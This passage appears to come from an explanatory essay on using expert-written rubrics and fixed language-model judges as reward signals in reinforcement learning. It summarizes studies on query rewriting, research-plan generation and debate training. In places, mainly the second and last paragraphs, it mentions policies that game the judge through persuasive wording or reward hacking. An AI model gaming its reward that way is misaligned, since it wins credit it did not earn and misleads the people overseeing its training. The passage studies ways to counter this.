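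Some developers ask human experts only once. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria. A fixed judge applied the rubric throughout training, and the judge's score made up 15% to 45% of the reward. The rest came from a formula that checked whether the search had found the answer.

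With the rubric, a document containing the answer appeared in the top three results for 74.0% of questions, compared with 71.9% without the rubric and 71.9% with the original question and no rewriting. The gain is small but held at all three weights. Bansal and colleagues didn't test a rubric written by a language model without the experts, so it isn't clear how much the 100 gradings contributed. The formula also made this an easier case for a fixed judge, because a policy can't use persuasive wording to get credit for a document that wasn't retrieved.

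Research plans may need less expert grading than the Haiku experiment suggests. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract research goals from published papers, with ten criteria for each goal. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write plans, using a fixed copy of the starting model as the judge. They gave the criteria only to the judge, and they penalized plans over a strict length limit to discourage padding.

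Machine-learning researchers evaluated the results only after training, in a study that took 225 hours. They preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the criteria. The training itself used no expert gradings, so finished papers seem to have supplied much of what an expert would otherwise have had to explain. This is consistent with the 39% that Ye and Benton recovered with an untrained judge. A similar blind comparison between the policy trained with a refreshed judge and the one trained with the untrained judge would show whether people can also see the gains that Claude measured.

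Even frequent refreshing assumes that the expert can still recognize a bad output. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) argues that debate, in which a copy of the policy points out flaws for the judge, is more likely than updating the reward model to keep working as policies become more capable. Such critiques might also help an expert who spends an hour on each experiment plan, since the next version of the judge is trained to treat any flaw the expert misses as a strength.
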